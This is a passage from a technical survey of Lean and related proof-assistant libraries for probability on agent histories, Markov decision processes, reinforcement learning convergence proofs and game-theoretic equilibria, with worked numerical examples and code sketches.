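    (p₀ ⊗ₘ e₀) (fun n => p n ⊗ₖ e n)
```

`Iic n` is the set of times from 0 to n, so `Iic n → A × O` is the type of histories up to time n. The measure `p₀` is the distribution of the first action, and `e₀` gives the distribution of the observation that follows it. The definition doesn't require these two to have total probability 1, so a theorem that uses it should include that assumption.

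As an example, take an agent with two slot machines. The left one pays 1 with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.3; otherwise they pay 0. The agent picks its first machine with a fair coin. After a win it plays the same machine again with probability 0.9, and after a loss with probability 0.2. Consider the history "left, 0, right, 1". The agent starts with left (0.5), the machine doesn't pay (0.4), the agent switches (0.8), and the right machine pays (0.3). The probability of this history is

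0.5 · 0.4 · 0.8 · 0.3 = 0.048.

The measure on infinite histories also assigns probabilities to events that depend on infinitely many rounds, such as playing left forever. After a round on the left machine, the agent stays there with probability 0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.2 = 0.62. It therefore plays left in all of the first n + 1 rounds with probability 0.5 · 0.62ⁿ. Playing left forever is at most as likely as each of these events, and their probabilities tend to 0 as n grows, so it has probability 0 and the agent eventually tries the right machine with probability 1.

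A downstream library already has definitions of this kind. *Defining an Algorithm*, in its documentation, describes an `Algorithm` structure with a measure for the first action and a policy kernel for each later step, and an `Environment` structure that mirrors it with kernels for the feedback. In *Bandit algorithms in Lean*, Degenne and Rauber prove that every such pair has a probability space for the interaction, and that the law of the history is unique. Because the law is unique, a proof can use whichever probability space is most convenient. Their *LeanBandits* project, for example, includes an "array model" of rewards. In the usual construction of that name, the rewards for each machine's first play, second play and so on are drawn in advance.

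The library's main results concern slot-machine problems like the one above, but its definitions let the feedback depend on the entire past, so an author could use them for a general agent without writing new infrastructure. One obstacle is that `trajMeasure` accepts only Markov kernels, whereas the environments in a universal mixture are semimeasures, whose probabilities may add to less than 1. Adding an observation that means "the environment has stopped" would supply the missing probability.

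Lean Machine Learning is a library with an algorithm framework and bandit results. Its first-year plan is to let users write randomised algorithms as runnable Lean programs and connect these to their formal specifications. This would partly fill a gap in Mathlib's computability files, which have no coin flips, but it wouldn't by itself show which policies are computable.

### Products of types

Lean treats (X × Y) × Z and X × (Y × Z) as different types, although on paper they are treated as the same set of triples. An element of the first has the form ((x, y), z), and an element of the second has the form (x, (y, z)). A function defined on one type can't be applied to an element of the other without a conversion.

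Lean treats (X × Y) × Z and X × (Y × Z) as different types, which affects the statement of the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem. The expression κ ⊗ₖ η ⊗ₖ ξ needs brackets, and if ξ expects its input in the form X × (Y × Z), then κ ⊗ₖ (η ⊗ₖ ξ) doesn't type-check. Time indices cause a similar problem. If the space can differ from one time to the next, Lean won't automatically treat an element of Xₙ as an element of Xₙ₊₁₋₁.

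Marion got around this by never working with pieces of a history. The kernel `partialTraj κ a b` takes the history up to time a and returns the entire history up to time b, not only the new part. The output of one such kernel then has exactly the type that the next one expects, so that

`partialTraj κ b c ∘ₖ partialTraj κ a b = partialTraj κ a c`

for a ≤ b ≤ c, with no conversions in sight. The conversions still exist, but they sit inside the definition, where users don't have to deal with them. Degenne adds that strict types have an advantage, since Lean refuses to compose two kernels that don't fit together and so catches many mistakes.

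Marion wrote in 2025 that only use by others would show whether this design works well. Several projects have since used the theorem. Besides the bandit library, *A Unifying Framework for Global Optimization* (2025) uses it for algorithms that search for the best value of a function f by sampling points. The algorithms' kernels depend on past points and the values of f at those points. Substituting f into the kernels makes them depend only on the past points, so the theorem applies to the sequence of points.

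Another mismatch arises in agent foundations because the computability and Kolmogorov complexity libraries represent a string of any length by the single type `List Bool`, while `traj` uses a separate type of histories for each length. A theorem about a *computable* policy needs both representations, so someone has to write a routine translation between them, with lemmas about extending a history by one step.

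### Tools for proofs about histories

The next table lists the other parts of probability theory that matter here. "Other repositories" means Lean code outside Mathlib.

| Topic | Where it is | Use for an agent that acts in separate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Filtrations, conditional expectation | Mathlib | what the agent knows at each step |
| Martingales, stopping times | Mathlib | how beliefs settle; waiting for an event |
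| Concentration inequalities | Mathlib | limits on bad luck |
| Markov chains | other repositories | environments without memory |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | definition in Mathlib, more elsewhere | prediction errors |
| Entropy | other repositories | uncertainty about a finite quantity |
| Brownian motion, Itô calculus | other repositories | none |

Mathlib's *Filtrations* defines a *filtration* as an increasing family of collections of measurable sets. The collection for time n contains the events whose occurrence can be determined from the history up to time n. By Mathlib's theorem `condExp_traj`, the expected value of a quantity given the history up to time b is its average over the sequences that the kernel `traj κ b` generates from that history. Defining an agent's expected future reward after a given history requires this result.

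A *martingale* is a sequence of random quantities whose expected next value, given the past, is the current value. An agent's beliefs have this property under its own predictions. In the weather example, the probability that today is good starts at 1/2. It rises to 2/3 if tomorrow is good, which has probability 0.6, and falls to 1/4 if tomorrow is bad. The expected new probability is 0.6 · 2/3 + 0.4 · 1/4 = 1/2.

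Kexing Ying and Degenne formalized Joseph Doob's convergence theorems and added them to Mathlib. The theorems imply that the agent's probability for any fixed hypothesis converges with probability 1 under the agent's own prior. If the true hypothesis has prior probability c > 0, convergence also has probability 1 under that hypothesis. This is because the prior gives every event at least c times the probability that the true hypothesis gives it, so an event with probability 0 under the prior also has probability 0 under the true hypothesis. The agent's probability for the true hypothesis need not converge to 1, since two hypotheses may predict the same data.

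A *stopping time* is a random time that the agent can recognise when it comes, such as the first payout from the right machine. The last payout isn't one, because recognising it requires knowing the future. Mathlib defines stopping times and has the optional stopping theorem, which implies that no rule for quitting by a fixed deadline makes a fair game profitable.

Concentration inequalities bound the chance of a long run of luck. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, shows that 100 independent payouts between 0 and 1 exceed their expected total by 20 or more with probability at most e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. An agent's payouts usually aren't independent, because it chooses each machine in light of earlier results. Mathlib therefore also has a version of the inequality's underlying condition for chains of kernels. Degenne's first definition of this version was too weak to prove that the sum of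 two quantities satisfying the condition also satisfies it. He discovered this only when he tried to prove that lemma, and then strengthened the definition. Basic lemmas count as infrastructure partly because trying to prove them can reveal that a definition is unusable.

#### Markov chains

In a *Markov chain*, the next state depends on the past only through the current state. Mathlib has everything needed to construct one, but David Ledvinka thought that the library didn't define the Markov property when he commented in *Stationary distribution of Markov chains*, a discussion that de Medeiros started in April 2025. Degenne pointed to a definition of an invariant measure, a distribution that the kernel leaves unchanged, but said that the library proved nothing about it. For the weather kernel, the invariant measure gives good weather a probability of 2/3, since 2/3 · 0.8 + 1/3 · 0.4 = 2/3.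 Markov chains were still on Buzzard's list of missing definitions in February 2026.

Atlas, the AI-written library of textbook mathematics, has filled part of the gap. One of its files builds the law of a Markov chain from `trajMeasure`, by turning a kernel on states into a kernel on histories that depends only on the last entry. Another defines finite Markov chains through a matrix of transition probabilities. The states must be the numbers 0 to M, so even the weather example has to encode its states as numbers. Atlas also uses `DiscreteFiltration` in place of Mathlib's `Filtration`, so an author may have to convert between the two before applying Mathlib's martingale theorems.

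Degenne pointed out a related gap in October 2025. If each kernel in a sequence depends only on the last state, the resulting random variables should satisfy the Markov property, meaning that the future is independent of the past given the present. Mathlib lacked the lemmas to derive this independence from the form of the kernels, and he considered them necessary for formalizing sequential machine learning algorithms. The bandit project has an appendix on conditional independence, and `condExp_traj` already gives the distribution of the future given the whole history, so the missing step looks short.

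#### Entropy and divergence

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how badly a forecast Q does when the data come from P. It is the average under P of log(P(x)/Q(x)), or infinity if P allows something that Q rules out. If the weather follows the 0.8 forecast and we use the 0.4 forecast, the divergence is

0.8 · log(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.6) ≈ 0.335,

with natural logarithms. With the two forecasts exchanged it is about 0.382.

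The *chain rule* for KL divergence says that the divergence between two laws of a history is the sum, over all rounds, of the expected divergence between their forecasts for that round. The divergence from the true law to a mixture is the mixture's expected excess log loss. If the mixture dominates the true environment with constant c, this divergence is at most log(1/c) for histories of any length. By the chain rule, the mixture's expected forecast errors, measured by divergence, therefore sum to at most log(1/c) over all rounds. This is the standard way to prove prediction bounds like Solomonoff's.

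In October 2025, Mathlib had a definition of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, `klDiv`, and a few of its properties. A separate project by Degenne and Lorenzo Luccioli contained the chain rule and the data-processing inequality (processing data never increases the divergence between two distributions), and they had begun to move this material into Mathlib. Entropy, the average of −log P(x), was not yet in Mathlib. Degenne had formalized it for finite sets, along with its chain rule, in a project on a theorem in additive combinatorics. That version is general enough for fixed-length histories of an agent with finitely many actions and observations.

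### Brownian motion and continuous time

Brownian motion is a random continuous path whose movement over any period of length t is normally distributed with variance t and independent of what came before. It is the basic model of noise in continuous time. Degenne and colleagues constructed it in Lean in 2025. They defined the joint normal distribution of the path's positions at any finite set of times, used Kolmogorov's extension theorem to combine these distributions into one measure, and then showed that one can choose the paths to be continuous.

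The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem constructs a probability measure on histories indexed by steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the extension theorem does the same for arbitrary sets of times. The extension theorem takes the finite-dimensional laws as given instead of building them from kernels, and unlike the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem it needs conditions on the spaces. The project also proved that Brownian motion starts afresh after any fixed time. It left for later the corresponding result for stopping times and the proof that Brownian motion is a martingale.

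On 1 December 2025 the move into Mathlib was still under way. The general measure theory had gone in early, including Carathéodory's theorem and the tools for consistent families of measures. Marion's proof of the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem relies on both. Brownian motion was apparently still in a separate package in June 2026, when *A Machine-Checked Itô Calculus for Brownian Motion* (2026) used that package to define integrals against a Brownian path and prove Itô's formula, the chain rule for such integrals.

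Formalizing an agent that acts in discrete steps requires none of the continuous-time results, because its history is a sequence and there is no path continuity to prove. If its actions and observations also come from countable sets, with every subset measurable, most of the measurability conditions in this part of Mathlib hold automatically. The formalization does require two things from the project. One is the extension theorem behind `traj`, and the other is the `HasLaw` notation, which lets an author state the distribution of the observation in round n without mentioning the rest of the history.

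## Markov decision processes and reinforcement learning

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an environment in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn to collect reward in such an environment by trial and error. Lean has proofs that two classic learning algorithms converge. Isabelle and Rocq have more of the older theory of planning in a known MDP, including the theorem that an optimal policy exists.

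### Values and the Bellman operator

A finite MDP has finitely many states and actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability p(t | s, a) that the next state is t. A *discount factor* γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count less, so that a reward n steps from now counts γⁿ times its amount. The *value* of a policy at s is its expected discounted sum of rewards when it starts from s. The *optimal value* is the highest value that any policy achieves there. One way to write this in Lean is:

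```lean
structure FinMDP (S A : Type*) [Fintype S] where
  r : S → A → ℝ
  p : S → A → S → ℝ
  nonneg : ∀ s a t, 0 ≤ p s a t
  total : ∀ s a, ∑ t, p s a t = 1

noncomputable def bellman {S A : Type*} [Fintype S]
    (M : FinMDP S A) (γ : ℝ) (v : S → ℝ) : S → ℝ :=
  fun s => ⨆ a, (M.r s a + γ * ∑ t, M.p s a t * v t)
```

The function `bellman` is the *Bellman operator*, T for short. It takes a guess v at the value of every state. For each state, it returns the best available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted guess for the next state. (With infinitely many actions, an author also has to assume bounded rewards, because Lean sets the supremum of an unbounded set of real numbers to 0.)

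The operator is a *contraction*, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together. Let ‖v − w‖ be the largest difference between v and w at any state. For a fixed action, replacing v with w changes the discounted guess by at most γ‖v − w‖, because the probabilities sum to 1. The maximum over actions can't change by more than the largest of these changes, so

‖Tv − Tw‖ ≤ γ‖v − w‖.

Banach's fixed-point theorem, which is in Mathlib, then gives exactly one v with Tv = v. It also shows that *value iteration*, which applies T repeatedly to any first guess, converges to v. This v is the optimal value, but proving that requires comparing it with the value of every policy, including randomized policies that use the whole history.

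Take two states and a discount of 0.9. In A the agent can only stay, which pays 1 per step. In B it can stay for 0.5 or move to A for 0. Staying in A forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so moving there from B is worth 0.9 · 10 = 9. Staying in B forever is worth only 5. Value iteration from zero gives:

| Steps | Value of A | Value of B | Best action in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | stay |
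| 2 | 1.9 | 0.95 | stay |
| 3 | 2.71 | 1.71 | move |
| 44 | 9.90 | 8.90 | move |
| limit | 10 | 9 | move |

From the third step on, the error in both states after n steps is exactly 10 · 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.108 after 43 steps and 0.097 after 44. The action with the highest estimated value is already the optimal one after three steps, when both states' values are still less than a third of their limits.

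### How the libraries represent chance

A policy's value is the expected total discounted reward over an infinite history. It equals the discounted sum of the expected rewards at each step, and defining it that way needs no measure theory in a finite MDP. Proving that a learning algorithm converges with probability 1 does need the probability measure on infinite histories.

*Formalizing Markov Decision Processes in Lean* describes MDPLib, a Lean project that defines a distribution without measures, as a finite set of non-negative weights that sum to 1. The weights can come from any ordered field, and with rational numbers every definition is a program that Lean can run. MDPLib's developers rejected Mathlib's probability library because it isn't computable, allows only real probabilities, and lacks quantiles and value at risk. *Value at risk* measures how bad an unlucky outcome is. If a policy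 earns 0 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise, its expected reward is 9, but its value at risk at the 5% level is 0.

MDPLib has proofs of the basic facts about expectation, conditional probability and value at risk. Its developers mark several other proofs as incomplete:

- One concerns what happens to the quantiles of a random quantity when a non-decreasing function is applied to it.
- Another should show that an MDP with S states and A actions has S · (S · A)ᵗ histories of t steps, which is 128 for two states, two actions and three steps. The library numbers the histories but lacks the proof that the numbering is one-to-one.
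- A lemma about the length of the histories in a related definition is also unproved.

The file for conditional value at risk contains only notes, and the table of contents doesn't list a Bellman operator or value iteration. The quantiles could still help with a theorem about quantilizers, which choose at random from the best few per cent of options and so need a quantile as the cutoff.

*TorchLean* (2026) is a Lean framework for neural networks. Its general definition of an MDP uses a Mathlib Markov kernel from state–action pairs to states, so the states can form any measurable space, such as the positions of a robot arm. The framework also includes Bellman operators and a small grid world as an example.

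*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) represents transition probabilities as both a matrix and a kernel. It uses the matrix for algebra and applies Mathlib's Ionescu-Tulcea theorem to the corresponding kernel to construct a measure on infinite sequences of states. Anyone who combines libraries with different probability types has to prove similar correspondences between those types.

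### Zhang's convergence theorems

Value iteration requires the rewards and transition probabilities, but *Q-learning* doesn't. The agent keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose it takes a in s, receives reward r and arrives in t. It then replaces q(s, a) with

q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max_b q(t, b) − q(s, a)),

where the step size α controls how far the estimate moves.

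We can try this on the example by adding an action that leads from A back to B and has reward 0. The optimal values are still 10 and 9. If all estimates start at 0 and α is 0.5, staying in A once raises q(A, stay) to 0.5. If the agent then returns to B and moves to A again, q(B, move) rises to 0.5 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.225. Over many rounds, these estimates should approach 10 and 9.

Zhang proved in Lean that with probability 1 all the estimates converge to the correct values. The theorem assumes that:

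- there are finitely many states and actions;
- the agent chooses its actions by a fixed policy while it learns;
- under that policy, the agent can get from any state–action pair to any other, and its returns to a pair aren't confined to multiples of some number greater than 1;
- the step size at time t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν strictly between 2/3 and 1.

A second theorem covers *linear temporal-difference learning*, which estimates the value of the fixed policy as a weighted sum of features of the state. The theorem also assumes that no feature is a linear combination of the others. The weights converge to a known limit, but if the features can't express the true value, that limit gives only an approximation of it.

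The third assumption rules out irreversible actions. In the original example, an agent that enters A never sees B again, so its estimates for B stop changing after finitely many updates and may stay wrong forever. Much of agent foundations is about agents that could make irreversible mistakes. The fixed policy is also restrictive, because a useful agent acts on what it has learned. Zhang expects that supporting policies that change during learning will require major changes to the library.

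#### A proof that fits Mathlib

The usual convergence proofs compare the algorithm with a differential equation. Zhang judged that approach not ready for Lean, because Mathlib has very few results on such equations and on control theory. The Lean proof uses a special case of the Robbins–Siegmund theorem instead. Let z₀, z₁, … be non-negative random quantities that shrink on average, apart from a small disturbance:

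E[zₙ₊₁ | the past] ≤ (1 − Tₙ) · zₙ + C · Tₙ².

If the positive numbers Tₙ have an infinite sum and their squares have a finite sum, then zₙ tends to 0 with probability 1. In the proof, zₙ is half the squared distance between the estimates and their limit.

The proof for Q-learning needs a distance that is a smooth function of the estimates. The Bellman operator contracts the largest difference, which isn't smooth, so Zhang uses the p-norm, the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute differences. This norm is smooth for p ≥ 2 and close to the largest difference when p is large. In the example with four state–action pairs and a policy that picks each action half the time, p = 55 is large enough.

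Successive samples also depend on each other, because each state affects the next. The proof uses the estimates only at selected times. Between these times, the noise splits into a part with mean zero given the past and a remainder small enough to control. The lower limit of 2/3 on ν comes from this technique. With independent samples, Zhang's theorems allow any positive step sizes whose sum is infinite and whose squares have a finite sum.

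Roughly 1,000 of the project's 10,000 or so lines prove a fact that people find obvious: given the past, the expected value of a function of the state k steps later is a weighted sum of the function's values, with weights from the k-th power of the transition matrix. Mathlib defines conditional expectation abstractly, and its measure on histories allows each step to depend on the entire past, so Zhang had to work through that construction to recover the matrix. The work took three months part-time. Zhang knew no Lean at the start and used Gemini and ChatGPT as tutors and search engines.

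Some of the results are useful beyond reinforcement learning. Zhang's *RL Theory in Lean*, the project's repository, includes a proof that a finite Markov chain satisfying the third assumption has exactly one stationary distribution. This fills part of Mathlib's gap on Markov chains. The files follow Mathlib's structure to make it easier to move them there later.

#### Agents that act on what they learn

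Lean has theorems about agents that change their behaviour as they learn, but these agents choose among slot machines. Degenne and Rauber proved bounds on *regret*, the expected reward an agent loses compared with always playing the best machine. One bound is for UCB, an algorithm that plays the machine with the highest sum of average payout and a bonus. The bonus is larger for machines the agent has rarely tried, so the agent keeps checking them, and its regret grows only logarithmically with time. Faber (2026) treats the same algorithm in *Verification of Discrete Upper Confidence Bound algorithm in Isabelle/HOL*. In April 2026, Lean Machine Learning listed no results on MDPs.

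### Planning theorems in Isabelle and Rocq

*Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2023) describes about 13,000 lines of Isabelle that cover much of a standard textbook by Martin Puterman. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz define value using the probability distribution over infinite histories and prove that the step-by-step definition agrees with it.

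The optimality proof starts with policies that can use the whole history. Given such a policy and a starting state, it constructs another policy that depends only on the time and the current state. At time n in state s, the new policy takes each action with the probability that the old policy takes it, given that the state at time n is s. Both policies then produce each state–action pair at each time with the same probability, so they have the same value. The search for an optimal policy can therefore ignore the rest of the history. If each state allows only finitely many actions, some optimal policy always picks the same action in the same state.

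They also verified four algorithms for finite MDPs and extracted programs from them. The four include value iteration and *policy iteration*, which alternates between computing a policy's value and improving the policy. Exact fractions grow and slow the programs down, so the researchers also let an unverified program do most of the computation and ran one verified step at the end. This is safe because T is a contraction, so if v and Tv are close, both are close to the optimal value, however v was computed.

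*CertRL* (Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues, 2020), an earlier library for Rocq, represents a distribution as finitely many outcomes with probabilities and defines value step by step. It proves that value and policy iteration converge to the best policy among those that always pick the same action in the same state. The theorem does not cover policies that randomise or use the history.

Their proofs use a rule for contractions. If a property is preserved under limits and by applying T, and it holds for some initial guess, then it holds for the fixed point. For example, the rule shows that A is worth at least as much as B without computing either value. The guess (0, 0) satisfies v(A) ≥ v(B). If v satisfies it, the new value of A is 1 + 0.9v(A) and the new value of B is at most 0.5 + 0.9v(A), so Tv satisfies it too.

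The next table compares the three systems. "Not listed" means that the result doesn't appear in the descriptions of Zhang's library, MDPLib or Lean Machine Learning. One of the large AI-written libraries could still contain a version of it.

| Result | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration finds the optimal value | not listed | yes | yes |
| Policy iteration finds an optimal policy | not listed | yes | yes |
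| A fixed choice of action in each state is optimal among all policies | not listed | yes | no |
| Faster variants of value and policy iteration | not listed | yes | no |
| Q-learning converges | yes | no | no |
| Linear temporal-difference learning converges | yes | no | no |

Isabelle has two further developments. *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (Chevallier and Fleuriot, 2021) proves the basic results for finite MDPs using matrices. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) covers a form of policy iteration that works with approximate values.

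The planning results for finite MDPs look easy to add to Lean, because the contraction argument is short and Mathlib has Banach's fixed-point theorem. The Isabelle proofs can also serve as a guide, and they are more reliable than the textbook. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz fixed a mistake in the textbook's correctness proof for Gauss–Seidel value iteration, which uses each new value as soon as it is available. They also had to change the algorithm's last step to prove that the resulting policy is close to optimal.

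### Histories, hidden states and infinite state spaces

Turner's theorem about keeping options open concerns finite MDPs, so the existing Lean definitions nearly suffice to state it. The statement also requires definitions of optimal policies and a probability distribution over reward functions. Leike's theorem about sampling hypotheses and the work on AIXI both require environments whose responses can depend on the whole history.

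The `Environment` structure in *Defining an Algorithm* covers such environments. It has no discount factor or optimal value, but an author can add both using Mathlib's `traj`.

Planning in such an environment reduces to planning in an MDP whose state is the history so far. With finitely many actions and observations, there are countably many finite histories. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz's *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (2026) proves its optimality theorems for countable sets of states, so an optimal policy exists if rewards are bounded and discounted. This should also apply to an agent that plans with a universal mixture, once an extra observation accounts for the mixture's missing probability. The reduction doesn't help with Q-learning, because Zhang's theorem requires finitely many states that the agent keeps revisiting, and a growing history never returns to an earlier state.

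In a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, the agent sees only an observation that depends on the hidden state. *Underactuated Robotics* describes the usual remedy, which is to track a *belief*, the probability of each hidden state given the history. Suppose the hidden state is A or B and never changes, and a sensor reports it correctly with probability 0.8. An agent that initially assigns A probability 0.5 assigns it 0.8 after one report of A, 0.941 after two and 0.985 after three. The belief contains everything the agent needs for planning, so a POMDP becomes an MDP whose states are beliefs. Even with two hidden states, a belief can be any number from 0 to 1, so the new state space is uncountable.

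No proof assistant appears to have a POMDP library. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz named POMDPs as future work in 2023. A Lean author could use Mathlib's posteriors to update beliefs about the hidden state, then average over that state to turn the POMDP into a history-dependent environment. This would be enough to define the POMDP's optimal value, but theorems about how that value depends on the belief need the uncountable state space. Some safety models also need POMDPs. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a cooperative game in which a robot must work out what a person wants, and showed that it reduces to a POMDP whose hidden state includes the person's goal.

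Defining an MDP takes more care when it has uncountably many states. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz's general definition assumes that some measurable rule always picks an allowed action, which is automatic when the states are countable. They construct the law of the history in this setting but prove optimality only for countable state spaces. Applying the Bellman operator again requires averaging the values it returned, so those values must be measurable, but a supremum over uncountably many actions may not be measurable. *TorchLean*'s kernels could represent a belief MDP in Lean. If it has finitely many actions, this particular difficulty disappears because the maximum of finitely many measurable functions is measurable.

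## Games and equilibrium concepts

An MDP has a single decision-maker. If the environment contains another agent with its own goals, each agent's best policy depends on what the other does, and theorems about such agents need concepts from game theory. Mathlib appears to have none of this theory, but several downstream Lean libraries have some, mostly for games with finitely or countably many strategies.

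### Strategic games and equilibria

A *strategic game* has a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every *profile*, which is a choice of one strategy per player. In matching pennies, two players called Row and Column each show heads or tails. Row wins if the coins match, and Column wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. A Lean definition of games and equilibria can be short:

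```lean
structure Game (N : Type*) (S : N → Type*) where
  payoff : ((i : N) → S i) → N → ℝ

def IsNash {N : Type*} {S : N → Type*} [DecidableEq N]
    (G : Game N S) (s : (i : N) → S i) : Prop :=
  ∀ i (t : S i),
    G.payoff (Function.update s i t) i ≤ G.payoff s i
```

`Function.update s i t` is the profile `s` with player `i`'s strategy changed to `t`. The profile `s` is a Nash equilibrium if no such change benefits the player who makes it. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because the loser always gains by switching.

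A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over pure strategies. If both players toss fair coins, neither can gain by changing strategy, because each would still win half the time. This is the game's only mixed equilibrium.

In a *correlated equilibrium*, a mediator draws a profile from a known distribution and tells each player only their own part, and no player gains by disobeying. For matching pennies, let p(H,T) be the probability that the mediator tells Row to show heads and Column to show tails. Row obeys "heads" only if p(H,H) ≥ p(H,T). The other three instructions give p(H,T) ≥ p(T,T), p(T,T) ≥ p(T,H) and p(T,H) ≥ p(H,H). These inequalities form a circle, so all four probabilities are 1/4, and two fair coins would do as well as the mediator. A mediator does help two drivers at a crossing, because a traffic light lets one go and stops the other, which the drivers can't guarantee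 by tossing separate coins.

### Nash's proof

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has a mixed equilibrium. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem: every continuous map from a nonempty, closed, bounded and convex set in finite-dimensional space to itself has a fixed point.

1. Given a mixed profile σ, let A(a) be the amount that a player would gain by switching to the pure strategy a, or 0 if switching wouldn't help. Let D be the sum of these gains over all the player's strategies.
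2. Define a new profile F(σ) in which the player uses a with probability (σ(a) + A(a)) / (1 + D). This shifts probability toward strategies that would do better. Apply the same rule to every player.
3. F is continuous, and the set of mixed profiles meets Brouwer's conditions, so F(σ) = σ for some σ.
4. For this σ, the formula in step 2 gives A(a) = D · σ(a). If D were positive, every strategy that the player uses would earn more than the player's current expected payoff. But that payoff is the average of what those strategies earn, so this is impossible and D = 0.
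5. No pure strategy is therefore an improvement. A mixed strategy earns an average of what pure strategies earn, so no mixed strategy is an improvement either.

For example, suppose Row shows heads with probability 0.8 and Column tosses a fair coin. Row can't gain by changing strategy. Column would win with probability 0.8 by always showing tails, a gain of 0.3, so F raises Column's probability of tails from 0.5 to 0.8/1.3, or about 0.615.

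Banach's theorem covers the Bellman operator but not F, because F need not be a contraction. In matching pennies, if a profile is close to the equilibrium, each application of F increases its distance from the equilibrium by about 12%. Applying F repeatedly therefore doesn't find the equilibrium, even though the proof shows that one exists.

### Brouwer and Kakutani in Lean

According to *Brouwer fixed-point theorem* in LeanEval, a collection of formal problems with a leaderboard, Mathlib has Banach's fixed-point theorem but not Brouwer's, which people have formalized in Isabelle, HOL Light and Coq. LeanEval's *Kakutani fixed-point theorem* says Mathlib also lacks Shizuo Kakutani's generalization, in which the map sends each point to a set of points and some point belongs to the set it is sent to. Game theorists use this version because a player can have many best responses. For example,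 every strategy Row has is a best response to a fair coin.

Mathlib may soon include Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. LeanEval's *Schauder fixed-point theorem* notes that Mathlib already had part of Sperner's lemma, which can be used to prove Brouwer's theorem combinatorially, and that someone had submitted Brouwer's theorem itself, which may have been merged since. As of its September 2026 release, though, the game-theory library described below still took its fixed-point theorems from a separate package, according to Reservoir's *GameTheory*.

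Brendan Seamas Murphy had proved Brouwer's theorem years earlier in Lean 3, but the proof wasn't usable in Lean 4. metakuntyyy (2024) wanted the theorem for game theory and asked in *Brouwer's theorem* about porting the proof. It used homology, an algebraic way to detect holes in a space, and had its own definition of a simplex. Mathlib's contributors had since rebuilt the library's homological algebra. Johan Commelin and Joël Riou advised rewriting the proof, using the old code as a blueprint.

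Later proofs in Lean 4 avoid homology. *Kakutani fixed-point theorem and Brouwer fixed-point theorem formally proven in Lean 4*, a repository by harfe, contains complete proofs of both theorems, based on a version of Sperner's lemma for cubes.

### From Scarf's theorem to Nash equilibria

*Formalization of Brouwer's Fixed point Theorem* (Lyu, 2025) announced another proof, which starts from a combinatorial theorem by Herbert Scarf. *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (Lyu and Li, 2026) extended that proof to Nash's theorem.

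The proof first treats a continuous map f on a *simplex*, the set of lists of n non-negative numbers that sum to 1. It covers the simplex with a grid of points whose coordinates are multiples of 1/l, and colours each grid point x with the index of a coordinate that f doesn't decrease. Such a coordinate always exists because the coordinates of x and of f(x) both sum to 1.

With two coordinates, the simplex is a line segment, and the colours show whether f moves a point left or right. If neither end is a fixed point, f moves both ends inward, so they have different colours. The colour therefore changes an odd number of times along the segment, so at least one pair of neighbouring grid points has different colours.

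Scarf's theorem generalizes this to any number of coordinates. A *room* consists of k grid points and k coordinates such that no grid point exceeds the room's smallest value in all k coordinates at once (with a rule for breaking ties). The room is *colourful* if its points have exactly those k colours. Removing a point from a room, or adding a coordinate to it, gives a *door*. The theorem states that the number of colourful rooms is odd, and one can picture the proof as a walk:

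1. Fix a colour and use only doors at which exactly that colour is missing. One such door leads in from outside.
2. Every other such door joins two rooms.
3. A colourful room has one such door. Any other room that has one has exactly two, so a walker who enters can leave by the second.
4. The walk from outside never repeats a room, so it must end in a colourful one. The remaining colourful rooms are the ends of other walks and come in pairs.

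Lyu and Li's proof counts doors rather than following paths through them, but the maintained code described in Reservoir's *Game Theory Formalization in Lean* now includes the path-following argument too.

Rooms shrink as the grid gets finer. Two points in a room differ by less than 2(n + 1)/l in each coordinate, and a coordinate that doesn't belong to the room is below (n + 1)/l. With three coordinates and l = 800, these bounds are 1% and 0.5%. Take a colourful room from each grid, and choose a subsequence in which the same coordinates belong to every room and the rooms converge to a point z. By continuity, f doesn't decrease any of those coordinates at z. The other coordinates of z are 0, so f can't decrease them either. Since the coordinates of z and f(z) have the same sum, f(z) = z.

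Nash's theorem needs one more step, because each player has a separate simplex of mixed strategies. Lyu and Li combine these into one larger simplex. In matching pennies, they halve and join (0.8, 0.2) for Row and (0.5, 0.5) for Column to get (0.4, 0.1, 0.25, 0.25). Rescaling each player's block to sum to 1 recovers the original strategies. This fails at a point like (1, 0, 0, 0), where Column's block is all zeros, so Lyu and Li first move such points toward the centre.

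The whole development has 4,768 lines, including 2,600 for Scarf's theorem and 584 for the file on Nash equilibria. *Nash Equilibria for Finite Games in Isabelle/HOL* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) did not need an equivalent of the earlier files, because Isabelle's analysis library already has Brouwer's theorem. Its mixed games require every player to have the same set of pure strategies, though one can duplicate strategies to make the sets match.

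#### Existence without fixed points

*An Existence Theorem of Nash Equilibrium in Coq and Isabelle* (Le Roux, Martin-Dorel and Smaus, 2017) proves that a two-player game with finitely many outcomes has a Nash equilibrium if every way of relabelling those outcomes as wins for Player 1 or Player 2 gives one of the players a winning strategy. Matching pennies does not meet this condition, since neither player can force a win.

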